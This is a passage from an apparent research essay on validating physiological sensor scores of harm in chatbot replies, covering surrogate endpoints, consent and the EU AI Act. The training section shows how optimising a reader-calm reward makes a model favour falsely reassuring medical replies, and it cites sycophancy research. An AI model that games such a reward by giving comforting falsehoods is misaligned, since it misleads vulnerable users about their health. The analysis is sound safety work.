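| 0.60 | 25.4% | 0.4 points |
| 0.10 | 34.1% | 9.1 points |

If the sensor mostly duplicates what the classifier already detects from the text, there would be little reason to pay for it.

The comparison should also include a short survey. In their review of cognitive load, Ayres and colleagues concluded that combining physiological measures with self-report worked best, so sensors could still be useful as a supplement. The study should also check the classifier, because outperforming a poor one would be weak evidence for a sensor. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies standards of validity and reliability to language models that grade text.

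*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) reports a comparison of this sort for preference instead of harm. Paid workers compared answers from two language models while software recorded their mouse movements and estimated their gaze from a webcam. Software that used only the text correctly predicted which answer a worker preferred about 55% of the time, and adding the mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Removing the mouse data, which is easier to collect, lowered accuracy more than removing the gaze data. However, the researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on, so 64% is probably too high.

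### Later outcomes and surrogate endpoints

The last step is to follow readers for weeks and find out whether those who read higher-scoring replies are worse off, after accounting for their condition at the start. The study would need many people. If 1% of readers suffer a lasting effect, a study of 5,000 would include only about 50 of them.

A developer who wants to rely on the score without such follow-up is using it as a surrogate endpoint, the medical term for a quick measurement that replaces the outcome people care about. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out four conditions for a valid surrogate. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the real outcome, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. The fourth and most demanding condition is that, among patients with the same surrogate value, those who had the treatment must do no better or worse than those who did not.

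Correlation alone does not meet this condition. After a heart attack, patients with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors expected drugs that suppress these beats to save lives. In a large trial, two such drugs suppressed the beats, but patients who took them died more than twice as often as those on a placebo.

For a chatbot, the treatment is a new version of the model. These invented figures show how a harm score could fail in the same way.

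| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Readers with a high signal | 50% | 10% |
| High-signal readers who are worse off a month later | 12% | 18% |
| Low-signal readers who are worse off a month later | 4% | 10% |
| All readers who are worse off a month later | 8% | 10.8% |

With both versions of the AI, a high physiological signal predicts a worse outcome for the reader. The new version produces far fewer high signals, yet it does more harm. If the signal had captured the whole effect of the change, only 4.8% of the new version's readers would have been worse off. Perhaps the new version is gentler but less accurate.

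A score that meets Prentice's conditions for one change to a chatbot may not meet them for another. Shorter replies could affect readers differently than warmer ones, so each kind of change needs some follow-up of its own.

### Training a model to lower the signal

Training makes this failure more likely because it reinforces whatever lowers the signal. A common method rewards high-scoring replies and penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original probability of each reply by *e*^(reward/*β*), then rescales the results to total 100%. A smaller *β* weakens the penalty, so training changes the model more.

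Suppose a model answers women who have found a breast lump, and the reward is higher when the reader stays calm.

| Kind of reply | Reward | Before training | Light training (*β* = 1) | Heavy training (*β* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and accurate | 0 | 60% | 28% | 7% |
| Gentle and accurate | 1 | 30% | 38% | 27% |
| Falsely reassuring | 2 | 10% | 34% | 66% |

Light training makes the gentle, accurate replies the developer wanted more common, but false reassurance grows faster. With heavy training, false reassurance displaces even the gentle, accurate replies. The readers' recordings would show steady progress throughout. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a similar condition for flattery, which increases when flattering replies are over-represented among the original model's highest-reward replies.

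A model can learn from a noisy signal, so noise does little to stop it from learning a consistent error, such as a preference for false comfort. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used EEG responses to perceived errors to help train an AI agent. The agent learned faster with the signals of nearly all 12 participants, even when the software decoded them only moderately well. Chang and colleagues nearly tripled the improvement from training by using their imperfect predictions of preference.

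There is some direct evidence that a soothing style can reduce accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) trained models to sound warmer, using instructions that asked for reassurance and validation of feelings while preserving every factual detail. The resulting models were nevertheless less reliable and more sycophantic. *Position* (2026) describes reports of users who became frightened during delusional conversations while the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation, and who took its supportive language as part of the evidence that the delusion was true.

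Rewarding kindness won't necessarily backfire. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) warns only about instructions that express support through validation, deference or avoidance of conflict. A developer could reward calm only among replies that had passed an accuracy check. The trained model would still need a new validation study, because it writes replies unlike those in the original study. The new study would have to assess harm with measures not used in training. The training has failed if the signal falls but those measures don't improve.

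### Consent and exposure to harmful material

Participants should know that the sensors may reveal reactions they would prefer to keep private or have not noticed themselves. A heart recording could also reveal a medical problem, so researchers need to decide beforehand whether to tell the participant. Participants should be able to stop at any time and have their data deleted.

Informed consent conflicts somewhat with accurate measurement, because a participant who expects insults will be less surprised by them than a user at home. But hiding the purpose of the study would be hard to justify when the material may hurt participants. A reasonable compromise is to warn them that some replies are unpleasant without saying which.

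Researchers cannot randomly assign people to content they expect to cause lasting injury, so the crossed experiment must use mild harm, which weakens the evidence. If a score correlates at 0.50 with harm across the full range of content, but the experiment covers only half the usual spread, the correlation drops to about 0.28. The experiment also would not show whether the relationship holds in severe cases. Screening out people with depression or recent trauma protects them but leaves the score untested on the people a chatbot could hurt most.

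To study later outcomes without adding harmful exposure, researchers could follow people who already use chatbots, or randomly offer some of them a version expected to be safer.

### The EU's limits on inferring emotions at work

In the European Union, it could be illegal for an AI company to put sensors on the people it already pays to rate replies. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which covers the amendments that took effect in July 2026, lists two new prohibitions but no change to this one. Violations fall in the highest penalty tier, €35 million or 7% of turnover.

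The justification for the ban is partly scientific. The European Union's *Recital 44* cites "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability", which closely match the second, fourth and fifth steps of the validation programme. But the ban has no exception for accurate systems. It also rests on concerns about privacy and the weak position of workers and students, which better sensors would not change.

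The ban on inferring emotions at work could apply to paid raters. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* defines "workplace" to include settings where contractors and volunteers carry out assigned tasks. The guidelines list heartbeats, EEG and eye tracking as sources of biometric data. They don't mention skin conductance, but the Act's definition covers physiological characteristics in general. The Commission also rules out general monitoring of stress at work as a safety measure. The ban doesn't cover inferring emotion from written text alone, which gives text classifiers a legal advantage over sensors.

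The guidelines are not binding, and parts of the law remain unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that EU data protection law defines biometric data more narrowly, as data that can identify a person. If that definition applied, the ban might not cover a skin conductance trace that could not identify anyone.

The AI Act has separate exemptions for research, which remain in the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act does not apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also does not apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A university validation study would probably be exempt, but data protection law would still apply. A company that routinely used a finished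 harm score on its raters would have a weaker case for exemption. It could argue that it was testing an unreleased chatbot, but the system that inferred the raters' emotions would already be in service.

Raters who find work through online platforms may have further protection. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) bars digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The rule is addressed to platforms, so it is less clear how it would apply to a client who recruits workers through one and records them with its own software.

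The AI Act bans emotion recognition in work and education. Elsewhere, it treats emotion recognition as high-risk, and the duties for such systems will apply from December 2027. A company could therefore validate a harm score in a university study and offer it to consumers under those rules, but still not be allowed to use it on its own raters.
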